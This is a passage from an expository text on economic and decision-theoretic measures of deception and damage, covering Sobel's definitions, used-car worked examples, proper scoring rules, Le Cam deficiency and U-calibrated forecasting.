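Let *s*\* be the true state and *P*(· | *m*) the receiver's full set of probabilities after message *m*. A damaging message, as before, is one that leaves her with a lower payoff in *s*\* than another message the speaker could have sent. Deception concerns only her beliefs. A message *m* is deceptive if there is another message *n*, one that gives the truth some probability, for which

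$$P(\cdot \mid m) = p\,P(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

Here *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives the truth zero probability. The receiver's beliefs after *m* are therefore a mixture of ρ and the beliefs she would have had after *n*. Sobel proves that this holds exactly when the odds of the truth against every other state are no higher after *m* than after *n*, and are lower against at least one.

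A message *m* is strongly deceptive if there is another message *n* for which

$$P(\cdot \mid n) = p\,P(\cdot \mid m) + (1-p)\,I_{s^*}$$

where *I* stands for certainty of the truth. To get from the beliefs after *m* to the beliefs after *n*, the receiver moves in a straight line towards the truth, and the ratios between the false states stay the same.

The seller of the crashed car says only that it passed its test. The buyer's probabilities are then 0.625 for a sound car, 0.25 for a bad gearbox and 0.125 for crash damage. If he had also mentioned some fresh paint, which is 13 times as common on crashed cars as on either of the other kinds, her probabilities would have been 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. A sound car would still be two and a half times as likely as a bad gearbox, so these beliefs lie on the line from her beliefs after the test message to the truth, with *p* equal to 0.4. Relative to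 the message that includes the paint, the message about the test alone is both deceptive and strongly deceptive.

Suppose instead that he could have mentioned an odd noise, which is rare in sound cars and common in the other two kinds. Her probabilities would have been 0.10 for a sound car, 0.65 for a bad gearbox and 0.25 for crash damage. The noise doubles the probability of crash damage, which is the truth, but it raises the probability of a bad gearbox by a larger factor. The odds of crash damage against a bad gearbox therefore fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. Relative to this alternative, the message about the test is not deceptive in either sense.

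When there are only two states, a belief can only move towards the truth or away from it, so the two definitions agree. They also agree if the seller could tell the buyer outright about the crash and she would believe him, because any message that leaves her in doubt is then strongly deceptive relative to the full truth. They can differ when every available message is partial, perhaps because buyers don't believe sellers' confessions or because the seller has only clues himself.

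### When a worse belief means a worse choice

If a message is strongly deceptive, no receiver who chooses rationally does better with it than with the alternative, whatever her options and payoffs. The proof needs only two facts. Let *a* be her best option after *m* and *b* her best option after *n*, and let *d(s)* be the payoff of *b* minus the payoff of *a* in state *s*. Since *a* is best after *m*, the average of *d* under those beliefs, *D_m*, can't be positive. Since *b* is best after *n*, the average of *d* under the other beliefs can't be negative. Because the second set of beliefs lies on the line,

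$$p\,D_m + (1-p)\,d(s^*) \ge 0$$

The first term is zero or negative, so *d(s\*)* must be zero or positive. This means that in the true state, the option she chooses after *n* has at least as high a payoff as the one she chooses after *m*. For the ordinary buyer the difference is 20, because she buys the crashed car after hearing about the test and declines it after hearing about the paint.

The difference can be zero, for example if both messages lead her to the same choice. To exclude such cases, Sobel calls a message influentially deceptive if it is strongly deceptive and no option is best after both messages. Such a message always damages her.

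Conversely, if the beliefs after *n* are not on the line, some receiver does worse with *n* than with *m*. Sobel shows how to construct one. She has a single risky option, which loses in the true state, and she takes it after *n* but not after *m*. The parts dealer is such a receiver. After hearing about the noise, she expects 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.95 from ordering a gearbox, so she orders one. The gearbox in the crashed car is fine, so she loses 1. She would have ordered nothing after hearing only about the test.

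The next table adds two alternatives and a third receiver, a restorer who plans to rebuild the bodywork but can't replace a gearbox. She gains 2 from a sound car, loses 6 if it needs a gearbox and loses only 1 if it has crash damage. The table gives each receiver's payoff when the car has in fact been in a crash.

| What the seller mentions | Beliefs (sound, gearbox, crash) | Ordinary buyer | Parts dealer | Restorer |
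|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test | 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| The test and fresh paint | 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The test, fresh paint and smooth gear changes | 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The test and a vibration at speed | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The test and an odd noise | 0.10, 0.65, 0.25 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All four additions raise the probability of the truth and save the ordinary buyer from losing 20, but only the fresh paint is certain not to harm a receiver with a different purpose. The smooth gear changes, for example, reassure the restorer about the one fault she can't repair, so she buys the car.

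The weaker definition has a matching result for a smaller group of receivers. Sobel calls preferences state specific if each state has exactly one right action, with a positive payoff α(*s*), and every other action has a payoff of zero. For example, an inspector might have to name a car's condition and earn a fee only if she is right. She names the state with the highest value of *P(s | m)* × α(*s*). If she would name the true state after *m*, and its odds against every other state are at least as high after *n*, she would also name it after *n*. So a receiver with state-specific preferences never does better with a deceptive message *m* than with the message *n* that makes it deceptive.

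If a message *m* is not deceptive relative to any alternative, some inspector does strictly better with *m* than with any of the alternatives. Her fees must make the odds after *m* only just good enough for her to name the true state. Any other message lowers the true state's odds against at least one rival, and she then names the wrong state. For example, suppose an inspector earns 2.4 for identifying crash damage, 1 for a bad gearbox and 0.4 for a sound car. After hearing about the test, her expected fee is 0.3 for naming crash damage and 0.25 for naming either of the others, so she correctly names crash damage. After hearing about the noise, her expected fee is 0.6 for crash damage and 0.65 for the gearbox, so she names the gearbox and earns nothing.

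Ties between the receiver's choices matter more here than under strong deception. Suppose the odds of crash damage against a sound car are the same after two messages, and the inspector's fees leave the receiver indifferent between naming one and the other. She might name the right one after the worse message and the wrong one after the better message. To exclude this, Sobel compares the messages using whichever of her tied choices would turn out best for her after each. His result about non-deceptive messages doesn't need this comparison, because it holds however she breaks ties.

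### Seven ways to be further from the truth

These two results are cases of a general pattern that Sobel (2023) set out in a talk, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*. He pairs each way of comparing beliefs with a family of preferences. One belief is further from the truth than another, in the relevant sense, if and only if no receiver with preferences in the family does better with it and at least one does worse. This wording also corrects his earlier result on strong deception, which he had stated for messages that damage a receiver "for every specification" of her preferences. No message does that, because a receiver who would act the same way whatever she heard loses nothing.

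*On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, UC Irvine's abstract for the talk, describes the pattern in the same terms, but there appears to be no published paper with the proofs. The slides also contain misprints, such as a definition of Kullback-Leibler deception that compares a belief with itself. The table gives the corrected definitions.

| Notion | Message *m* is more deceptive than *n* if | Receivers it harms |
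|---|---|---|
| Strong | The beliefs after *n* lie on the line from the beliefs after *m* to the truth | Any |
| Constrained | The truth is less likely after *m*, and no other state is less likely | Bettors who can back any one state or keep their money |
| Proportional | The odds of the truth are no higher after *m* against any other state, and lower against at least one | People with one right action per state |
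| Kullback-Leibler | The truth is less likely after *m* | Bettors who spread their money and value it logarithmically |
| Zenith | The truth is the most likely state after *n* but not after *m* | People with one right action per state, all equally valuable |
| Binary-action | An acceptable state is less likely after *m* when the true state is acceptable, or more likely when it isn't | People who accept or reject an offer |
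| Monotone | *m* is more strongly deceptive, or the truth is the lowest state she thinks possible and *m* shifts her beliefs upwards, or it is the highest and *m* shifts them downwards | People who want more of something the better its state |

Four of the families can be pictured as people betting on the car's condition. If the payout is the same for every state, a bettor who wants to win as much as possible backs the state she thinks most likely. She wins only if that state is the true one, so zenith deception is the right comparison. If the payouts differ, she is in the inspector's position, and proportional deception is the right comparison. If she can also keep her money, a message may hurt her by making a false state likely enough to bet on, even if the true state has become more likely relative to every false one. Constrained deception covers this case.

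The fourth bettor spreads all her money over the states and values her winnings logarithmically, so doubling them is always worth the same to her. Her best plan is to divide the money in proportion to her probabilities, so what she gets in the true state depends only on the probability she gave it. The logarithm is also a proper scoring rule, so this comparison treats the receiver as if her only aim were to forecast accurately.

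The slides make one substantive error by also counting a message as constrained deceptive whenever it gives the truth no probability, whatever it does to the other states. By that rule, a lie that convinced everyone that the crashed car was sound would be worse than the true message about the test. But suppose a parts dealer would gain 4 from a needed gearbox, instead of 2, and lose 1 otherwise. After hearing about the test, she expects 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 from ordering a gearbox, so she orders one and loses 1. If she had believed the lie, she would have ordered nothing. She belongs to the family of bettors who can keep their money, so the lie should not count as worse for that family.

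The notions also differ in how many beliefs they can rank. The next table shows whether the bare message about the test is more deceptive than each alternative the seller could have sent. For binary-action deception, only a sound car is acceptable. For monotone deception, crash damage is the lowest state and a sound car the highest. The last column gives the share of all possible sets of three probabilities that are better than the buyer's, with every set weighted equally.

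| Notion | Paint | Paint and smooth gears | Vibration | Noise | Share of beliefs that are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | No | No | No | 0% |
| Constrained | Yes | Yes | No | No | 31% |
| Proportional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 63% |
| Kullback-Leibler | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 77% |
| Zenith | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 33% |
| Binary-action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 86% |
| Monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 70% |

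The first four notions are nested, so a message that is deceptive under one is also deceptive under the weaker ones. The less a critic knows about the receiver's preferences, the fewer pairs of beliefs she can rank. A critic who knows nothing about the receiver has to use strong deception, and the beliefs that count as better then form a single line with no area. If she learns that the receiver has one right action for each state, more than half of all possible beliefs count as better.

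Zenith deception has a low figure for a different reason. All the receivers in its family act alike, so they never disagree about which belief is better, but many pairs of beliefs are unranked because the receivers would do equally well with either. A message can also be zenith deceptive when it raises the probability a receiver gives to the truth. Suppose a car has crash damage, and a buyer gives that a probability of 0.34, against 0.33 each for a bad gearbox and a sound car. A message that rules out a bad gearbox and raises crash damage to 0.45 and a sound car to 0.55 is zenith deceptive, because the buyer no longer thinks crash damage is the most likely.

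Binary-action deception ranks most pairs, but the critic must know which states the receiver would accept. For the parts dealer, the acceptable state is a bad gearbox. By her standard, the message about the noise is more deceptive than the message about the test, because it raises the probability of a bad gearbox from 0.25 to 0.65 when the gearbox is fine. The ordinary buyer's standard reverses the ranking.

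Sobel suggests choosing a notion of deception that fits the kind of decision the receiver faces. Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars as harmless to the environment while hidden devices disguised their emissions in government tests. A customer deciding whether to buy one has only two options, so a critic can ask whether the advertising made a clean car seem more likely than the truth or silence would have. For a customer choosing among several products, proportional deception is more suitable.

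The concept of monotone deception fits a customer deciding how much to buy. Kellogg advertised that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20 per cent more attentive than those who skipped breakfast. According to Sobel, the FTC objected that half of the children in the study showed no increase. If the cereal does nothing for attention, the true state is the lowest possible one, and the more a claim makes people buy, the more deceptive it is.

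The comparison is much stricter when the true state lies in the middle. Suppose the car needs a gearbox, which is worse than being sound but better than having crash damage. Some buyers lose by being too optimistic and others by being too pessimistic, so a message that corrects one error may cause the other. Monotone deception then requires the same straight line as strong deception.

### Why harm is not part of the definition

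Sobel defines deception without reference to the receiver's payoff, although regulators require a material effect on the consumer. Because he has separate terms for deception and damage, he can describe deception that does no harm. A doctor may withhold the details of a terminal illness to spare a patient pain, or someone may deceive a friend to keep her from harming herself. If the definition required harm, these acts would not count as deception, and we could not ask whether the results justified the deception.

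Defining deception separately from harm also makes it possible to prove or disprove a link between them. If "deceptive" meant "harmful to the receiver", deception would harm her by definition. With separate definitions, the results show exactly which receivers a certain kind of false belief will hurt.

The separation is less complete than it looks, however. Sobel concedes that he has too many definitions and concludes that the right one depends on what is known about the receiver's preferences. A critic who chooses proportional deception as the definition in effect chooses to protect people with one right action in each state, and a critic who chooses Kullback-Leibler deception chooses to protect forecasters. In the car example, neither definition accounts for the parts dealer, who does worse when she hears about the vibration.

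Sobel also calls a deceptive message a bluff if the speaker would have preferred to send a different message had the receiver known the truth. A player who bets heavily on a poor hand in poker is bluffing, because her opponents would call the bet if they could see her cards. A deceptive message need not be a bluff or benefit the speaker.

### Deceived by a speaker worth hearing

A receiver who is right to listen to a speaker can still sometimes be fooled, just as poker players who know that their opponents bluff sometimes fold to a bluff. Sobel gives an example from the economist Kristóf Madarász in which a buyer can pay to check what a seller tells her.

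Suppose a car is worth either 0 or 1 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller knows which and calls it good or bad. He earns 1 by calling it good but pays a penalty of 2 if an inspection then shows that it is bad. The buyer estimates the car's value and loses the square of her error. Her inspection cost is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 0.375, and only she knows it.

In equilibrium, owners of good cars always call them good, and owners of bad cars do so one time in three. Three-quarters of the cars called good are good, so the buyer values them at 0.75 if she doesn't inspect them, and her expected loss is 0.1875. She inspects whenever inspection costs less than that, which is half the time. The owner of a bad car who lies therefore expects 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the same as he gets by admitting the truth, so he is willing to do either.

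The lie is strongly deceptive, since the truth would have made her certain that the car was bad. If she doesn't inspect the car, she loses 0.56, whereas she would have lost nothing if he had been honest. She knows how often sellers lie, and her beliefs are correct on average. Listening to sellers still reduces her average loss to 0.094, from the 0.167 she would lose if she ignored them and relied on inspections alone. When an owner admits that his car is bad, she can be certain of it without paying for an inspection.

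Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, would deny that she has been deceived. They define deception as inducing and exploiting false beliefs, and they consider a belief false only if it conflicts with the receiver's prior information or with how the speaker actually behaves. By that standard, nobody can be deceived in equilibrium. They compare her belief with the best one she could form from the message, while Sobel compares it with the belief another message would have given her.

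The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes the same puzzle in animals. A predator copies the mating signal of its prey, and the prey evolve to expect this. If mates and predators send the same signal, it no longer shifts the prey's beliefs, so it is unclear whether it is still deceptive. Sobel's answer depends on what else the predator could do. If sending no signal would have made the prey more likely to believe that it was a predator, the signal still deceives them. If the prey react the same way whatever they see, nothing can deceive them, but they can no longer use signals to find mates.

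A receiver can even be damaged without being deceived. Suppose a car's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the buyer's best offer equals the quality. Again she loses the square of any error. The seller always wants an offer 0.1 above the quality, and he can describe the car only as "fair" or "good". In equilibrium he says "fair" if the quality is below 0.3, and she offers 0.15. Otherwise he says "good", and she offers 0.65. He switches at 0.3 because his preferred offer there is 0.4, halfway between the two offers.

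She would rather he switched at 0.4. If the quality is 0.35, she loses 0.09 when she hears "good", but she would have lost only 0.04 if she had heard "fair". The message is therefore damaging, but it isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition, because "fair" would have made her certain that the quality was below 0.3, leaving the true quality with no probability. She would have lost less after "fair" only because her offer would have been closer to the true quality, and the definition treats all false states alike. Sobel suggests that where states have a natural order or distance, a better definition would also take account of how far off a belief is.

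On average, the buyer loses about 0.03 if she listens to this seller, compared with about 0.08 if she ignores him and always offers 0.5. But for the one car in ten with quality between 0.3 and 0.4, his message leaves her worse off than the other message would have. This can't happen in equilibrium if the speaker and receiver want the same outcome, because the speaker would always choose the message that was best for the receiver.

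## When the receiver's decision is unknown

Sobel's families of preferences help a critic who knows roughly what kind of choice the receiver faces. Often the critic doesn't know that, and so has no single decision from which to calculate a loss. A weather forecaster speaks to farmers, cyclists and people planning weddings. A magazine that gives general advice on used cars can't tell whether a reader wants to buy one, sell one or strip one for parts. The reader may also use the advice years later, for a purpose she didn't have when she read it.

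### The largest possible loss

A cautious critic can assume that the receiver faces whichever decision would make her beliefs cost her the most. This requires a common scale, so suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let *q* be the probability that the receiver gives to the true state *s*\* after the message, and let the baseline be full information. She chooses option *a*, although option *b* is the best one in *s*\*. As before, let *d(s)* be the payoff of *b* minus the payoff of *a* in state *s*. Since she chose *a*, the average of *d* under her beliefs can't be positive:

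$$q\,d(s^*) + \sum_{s \ne s^*} P(s \mid m)\,d(s) \le 0$$

No difference between two payoffs can be lower than −1, and the false states have a total probability of 1 − *q*. The sum is therefore at least −(1 − *q*), so *d(s\*)* can be at most (1 − *q*)/*q*. It can't exceed 1 either, which gives

$$L_{\max} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1-q}{q}\right\}$$

After hearing only that the crashed car passed its test, the buyer gives crash damage a probability of 0.125. The ratio is 0.875/0.125 = 7, so the largest possible loss is 1. A buyer who gets 1 for correctly saying whether the car has been in a crash, and 0 otherwise, would lose that much. If the seller also mentions the fresh paint, the probability rises to 0.65 and the largest possible loss falls to about 0.54. A buyer could lose that much if one option pays 0.54 when the car has crash damage, another pays 1 when it doesn't, and each pays nothing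 otherwise. Both are worth 0.35 to her on average, so she might pick the second, which pays nothing because the car has crash damage.

Any belief that gives the truth a probability below one half therefore leads to the largest possible loss for some receiver. This makes the worst case a crude measure. A doctor who narrows a hundred equally likely diagnoses to three has told the patient a great deal, but the worst-case loss is 1 both before and after.

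The worst case doesn't help compare two partial messages either. Someone who gets 1 for correctly saying whether the car is sound would lose all of it by hearing about the test instead of the odd noise, and someone who gets 1 for correctly saying whether the gearbox works would lose all of it by hearing about the noise instead of the test. A critic who wants to avoid the worst outcome therefore has no reason to prefer either message.

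Le Cam's deficiency applies the same caution to whole reporting policies, and here it is more informative. When no added noise will turn report *X* exactly into report *Y*, as Blackwell's ranking requires, deficiency measures how close it can get:

$$\delta(X,Y) = \min_G \max_s \max_N \left|\sum_{n \in N}\Big(\sum_m G(n \mid m)\,P_X(m \mid s) - P_Y(n \mid s)\Big)\right|$$

For a given rule *G* for adding noise, the worst-case error is the largest error the imitation makes in the probability of any set of messages *N* in any state *s*. The deficiency is the smallest worst-case error that any rule can achieve. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) presents a theorem from Le Cam's work that links deficiency to decisions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the deficiency is ε, a receiver with *X* can come within ε of whatever she could achieve with *Y*, in every state.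 For at least one receiver, the shortfall is as large as ε.

A buyer who knows that the seller retests once after a failure and mentions only the last result could imitate a single honest test by treating one pass in seven, chosen at random, as a failure. She would then wrongly count one undamaged car in seven as a failure. She would also count crashed cars as passes 10/21 of the time instead of 1/3, which is again 1/7 too often. No other rule does better, so the deficiency is 1/7. For the seller who retests without limit, it is 1/3.

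Deficiency also measures how far each of two reports falls short of the other when Blackwell's ranking does not order them. A report on the roadworthiness test falls short of a report on the gearbox by 1/2, while the gearbox report falls short of the test report by 1/3. *On Experiments* (2025) shows that with more states and messages, the calculation is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

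The worst-case loss may be much larger than the loss to a particular receiver. The ordinary buyer's payoffs range from −20 to +10, so a deficiency of 1/7 allows a loss of up to 30/7, or about 4.3 per car. But retesting once reduces the report's value to her by only 1.33.

### Averaging over many decisions

A critic can average over all the decisions that somebody might face, instead of focusing on the unluckiest receiver. Suppose a car owner can pay *c* for a warranty that saves her a loss of 1 if the car has crash damage. If she assigns probability *p* to crash damage, she expects to lose *p* without the warranty, so she buys it when *p* is greater than *c*.

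If the car has crash damage, she should have bought the warranty. She loses 1 − *c* if she didn't, and nothing if she did. If there is no damage, she loses *c* if she bought the warranty and nothing if she didn't. Now suppose that *c* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Her average loss is

$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \ \text{ if there is damage,} \qquad \int_0^p c\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2} \ \text{ if there is none.}$$

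The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The owner's average loss is exactly half the Brier score, so the score is proportional to an average of decision losses, even though its definition doesn't involve decisions.

The next table applies this to the five things that the seller of the crashed car could mention.

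| What the seller mentions | Probability of crash damage | Largest possible loss | Average loss over warranties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test | 0.125 | 1 | 0.38 |
| The test and an odd noise | 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 |
| The test and a vibration at speed | 0.50 | 1 | 0.13 |
| The test, fresh paint and smooth gear changes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.13 |
| The test and fresh paint | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Messages with the same worst-case loss have different average losses when we consider only decisions about crash damage and assume that every price is equally likely.

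The warranty can stand for any choice between two options when only one yes-or-no fact matters. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) uses the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, her payoff is −1 with the umbrella and −4 without it. If it stays dry, it is −2 with the umbrella and 0 without it. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so that 1 can't affect her choice. Setting it aside, she loses 3 if she leaves the umbrella at home and it rains, and 2 if she carries it and it doesn't. Dividing both losses by their total of 5 gives 0.6 and 0.4. Alice's problem is therefore the warranty problem with a price of 0.4 and all losses multiplied by 5. She takes the umbrella if she thinks the chance of rain is above 0.4, and the 5 represents how much is at stake.

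Different decisions have different cutoffs and different stakes. Levinstein multiplies the probability density of facing a decision with cutoff *c* by the expected stakes of such a decision, which gives a weight *w(c)*. The average loss from holding probability *p* is then

$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc \ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

The mathematics comes from Schervish's *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Every choice of weights gives a proper scoring rule and, with some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to some choice of weights. If every range of cutoffs has some weight, the rule is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects a worse score from reporting any probability except her real one. If the owner were certain that no warranty would cost between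 0.2 and 0.3, she would make the same decisions with any probability in that range.

Any decision problem, with any number of options, produces a proper scoring rule. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) scores a belief by the loss from the option that someone with that belief would choose. A person who minimises her expected loss thinks her own choice is at least as good as the one she would make with different beliefs. She therefore expects her own beliefs to score at least as well as any others, which is the definition of propriety.

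Frankel and Kamenica reach a similar result for news. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, they call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state. If both come from the same decision problem, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information.

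In the warranty example, an owner who gives crash damage a probability of *p* expects to lose *p*(1 − *p*)/2 by not knowing the truth, and news that moves her from *p* to *r* is worth (*r* − *p*)²/2. Her prior is 0.3, so her uncertainty, measured by this expected loss, starts at 0.105. An honest test lowers it to 0.055 after a pass, which happens with probability 0.8, and to 0 after a failure. Her uncertainty after the test therefore averages 0.044, a fall of 0.061. News of a pass is worth 0.015 and news of a failure 0.245, which also averages 0.061. If the news reveals the truth, its value is the owner's decision loss against full information. A valid measure of information, a proper scoring rule and an average decision loss thus describe the same quantity.

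### Who chooses the weights

A critic who averages over the receiver's possible decisions has to choose how much weight to give each one. Using a familiar score sets those weights, perhaps without the critic noticing. Levinstein works out the weights behind three common scores.

| Score | Weight on cutoff *c* | Decisions that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | Constant | None |
| Logarithmic | 1 / [*c*(1 − *c*)] | Those with cutoffs near 0 or 1 |
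| Spherical | 1 / (2*c*² − 2*c* + 1)^(3/2) | Those with cutoffs near 0.5 |

He thinks none of the scores fits real life exactly. Someone who thinks the chance that her house will burn down this year is 0.01 will pay much more for insurance than someone who thinks it is 0.0001, so the logarithmic score is roughly right for fires. But that score also gives weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which doesn't affect anyone's insurance. Most decisions about rain depend on whether its probability is above or below about a half, which suits the spherical score better.

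The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the logarithmic score on similar grounds. It makes giving zero probability to something that then happens "an unforgivable sin", because the penalty is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of next-day solar flares in 2016 and 2017, and this penalty changes their ranking. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better. But their logarithmic score was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. Which forecasts were more misleading depends on whether any receiver had staked everything on a forecast of zero.

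Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend looking at every cutoff before averaging across cutoffs. They plot a forecaster's average loss against the cutoff, a graph called a Murphy curve. The area under the curve is the Brier score, and its height at a cutoff of 0.5 is the share of events the forecaster got wrong. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's everywhere, her forecasts are better for every user, whatever the weights. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's curve lay below the Korean agency's in this way. If the curves cross, they show which users would be better off with which forecaster. Ranking forecasters by their Murphy curves is the same kind of ranking as Blackwell's, except that it compares past forecasts taken at face value, including badly calibrated ones.

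A measure's weights can also be hard to see. Medical researchers often judge a diagnostic score by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that the score ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The statistician David Hand showed that, for well-calibrated scores, this means averaging over how serious each kind of error might be, using weights that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls undesirable. The range of possible weights is very wide. According to *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026), almost any way of scoring the probability given to an event that happens belongs to some proper scoring rule, as long as a higher probability never scores worse. Someone who wants to excuse a speaker can therefore usually find a mix of decisions in which the speaker's message did little harm.

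The weights given to different questions matter, as well as the weights within each question. Suppose people might buy warranties against either crash damage or a bad gearbox, at random prices as before. The seller of the crashed car can mention only the test or also mention the odd noise. Over both kinds of warranty, the average losses total 0.41 after the test alone and 0.49 after the noise is added, because the noise makes people suspect a gearbox that works. If people might also bet on whether the car is sound, the totals become 0.61 and 0.50, so mentioning the noise is now better. Levinstein proposes weighting each question by how likely it is to affect a decision and how much is at stake, so a belief about whether it will rain should count far more than one about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. A receiver can apply this to her own beliefs because she knows something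 about her life, but a critic who applies it for her has to guess the weights.

### Forecasts that protect every user

Nobody needs to choose weights if a speaker can keep the loss small for all users at once. A single message can't do this, since any doubt about the truth will hurt some user, but a forecaster who speaks every day may be able to do it on average. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster who gives users a probability of rain each morning without knowing their payoffs. Each user takes the forecast at face value and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. The base rate is the share of days on which it rained, which is known only afterwards. A user's regret is the total payoff she would have had if the forecaster had announced the base rate every day, minus the total she actually got.

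A good Brier score doesn't protect every user. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, it rains on half of the days, and a forecaster who announces either 0 or 100 per cent is right 80 per cent of the time. Her Brier score is 0.2 per day, better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50 per cent. One user has a bet that wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, and her only alternative is the opposite bet. If the forecast were always 50 per cent, the user would bet on rain every day and make 0.4 per day on average. She makes only 0.3 by following the better-scoring forecasts, because she loses 0.9 whenever the forecaster wrongly rules out rain. The researchers prove that, under any bounded proper scoring rule, a forecaster can score as well as one who always announces the base rate and still leave some user worse off by a fixed amount per day.

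Users are safe if the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecaster says 30 per cent. If a forecaster says *p* on *n_p* days, of which *m_p* turn out wet, her calibration error is the sum of |*p n_p* − *m_p*| over all the probabilities she uses. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no user's total regret can exceed four times this error.

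Calibration is a stricter requirement than necessary, however. Suppose a rain forecaster who is perfectly calibrated at 50 per cent starts moving each forecast slightly towards the truth, such as 50.03 on one wet day and 49.98 on one dry day, and never repeats a number. Every user is at least as well off as before, but the calibration error becomes very large, because each forecast now forms its own group of one day.

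Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define the U-calibration error of a series of forecasts as the largest total regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have. For yes-or-no events, they show that it is enough to check users with two options, because the worst regret among them is at least half of the worst regret overall. If a dealer says that every one of his cars has a 62.5 per cent chance of being sound, and only half of them are, he hurts the customers who would buy at 62.5 per cent but not at 50. A customer who needs to be 80 per cent sure is unaffected, because she doesn't buy either way.

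The paper also gives a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error over *T* days grows only in proportion to √*T*, whatever the weather does. Over 10,000 days, that is an average regret of about 0.01 per day, times a constant. No forecaster can guarantee this rate for calibration error, which in the worst case grows at least as fast as *T* to the power of 0.528.

The method has to include some randomness. Suppose that wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, and a forecaster always announces the past frequency of rain. These forecasts would do well on the Brier score, but the past frequency is exactly a half before each wet day and slightly more before each dry day. Someone who prepares for rain only when its probability is above a half is then wrong every day, whereas she would be right half the time if she always prepared or never did. Adding a little noise to the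 forecasts breaks this pattern.

The noise adds regret for some users, and *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out to reduce it. In the paper's example, it never rains. Over 10,000 days, Kleinberg and colleagues' method would have at least a 12 per cent chance of announcing certain rain on every day from the second to the 101st. This is harmless if the standard is √*T*, which is 100 here, but a user whose loss is the Brier score could have had total regret proportional to log *T*, which is about 9. The warranty buyer with random prices is such a user, so the case is not unusual. The new method adds noise that shrinks as the record of past days grows. It keeps regret close to √*T* for every user with bounded payoffs and proportional to log *T* for those whose losses vary smoothly with the forecast.

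Other researchers have strengthened the guarantee. Regret against the base rate compares a user with someone who does the same thing every day. Swap regret also includes what she could have gained by replacing one of her options with another every time she chose it. According to Frongillo and colleagues, Hu and Wu showed in 2024 that a forecaster of yes-or-no events can keep swap regret close to √*T* for all users, and Luo and colleagues reduced it to about the cube root of *T* in 2025 for a class of smooth losses.

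U-calibration sets a generous baseline for judging whether forecasts mislead. A forecaster who knew the base rate and announced it every day would have an error of zero, even if she could see a storm coming. The guarantee protects users from being worse off for trusting her, but it doesn't stop her from withholding information. It also covers only the average over many days, so a single forecast can still be disastrous for someone. The guarantee is harder to check when there are more than two possible outcomes, like the three states of the car. Kleinberg and colleagues show that forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still serve some users badly.

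### Asking the receiver, or guessing

A speaker talking to one person can often find out what that person wants to know and why. The linguist Robert van Rooij argues in *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (published as van Rooy, 2003) that people ask questions because they have decisions to make, and that the decision determines what counts as an answer. In his example, a flight attendant asks a passenger leaving a plane whether she knows where she is, and "Helsinki" is enough. If a taxi driver asks her the same thing as she gets out of his cab, the same answer shows that she is lost.

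On his account, an answer resolves a decision problem if some option is at least as good as every other in all the states the answer leaves possible. "The car isn't sound" resolves the ordinary buyer's problem, because she should decline whether the fault is the gearbox or crash damage. It doesn't resolve the problem for the parts dealer, who needs to know which fault it is.

Van Rooy offers two measures of how useful an answer is. The first is Raiffa and Schlaifer's value of a single result. The second is the change in what the receiver expects to gain once she hears the answer, which, unlike the first, can be negative. The keen buyer plans to buy the car and expects to gain 1. If she hears that it failed its test, she declines and expects 0. The news is worth 20 by the first measure, because it saves her from buying a crashed car, and −1 by the second, because it lowers her expected gain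 by 1.

A speaker who knows the truth shouldn't always give the answer that scores highest. In *On Relevance Scale Approaches*, the linguist Benz argues that the best answers are not always the most relevant ones in this decision-theoretic sense. Suppose the seller knows that the car needs a gearbox. "It passed its test" is worth 2.5 to the ordinary buyer by either of van Rooy's measures, because it turns a refusal into a purchase that she expects to gain from. "It needs a gearbox" is worth 0, because she would have declined anyway. The higher-scoring answer leads her to lose 5, because both measures are based on the receiver's probabilities and not on what the seller knows.

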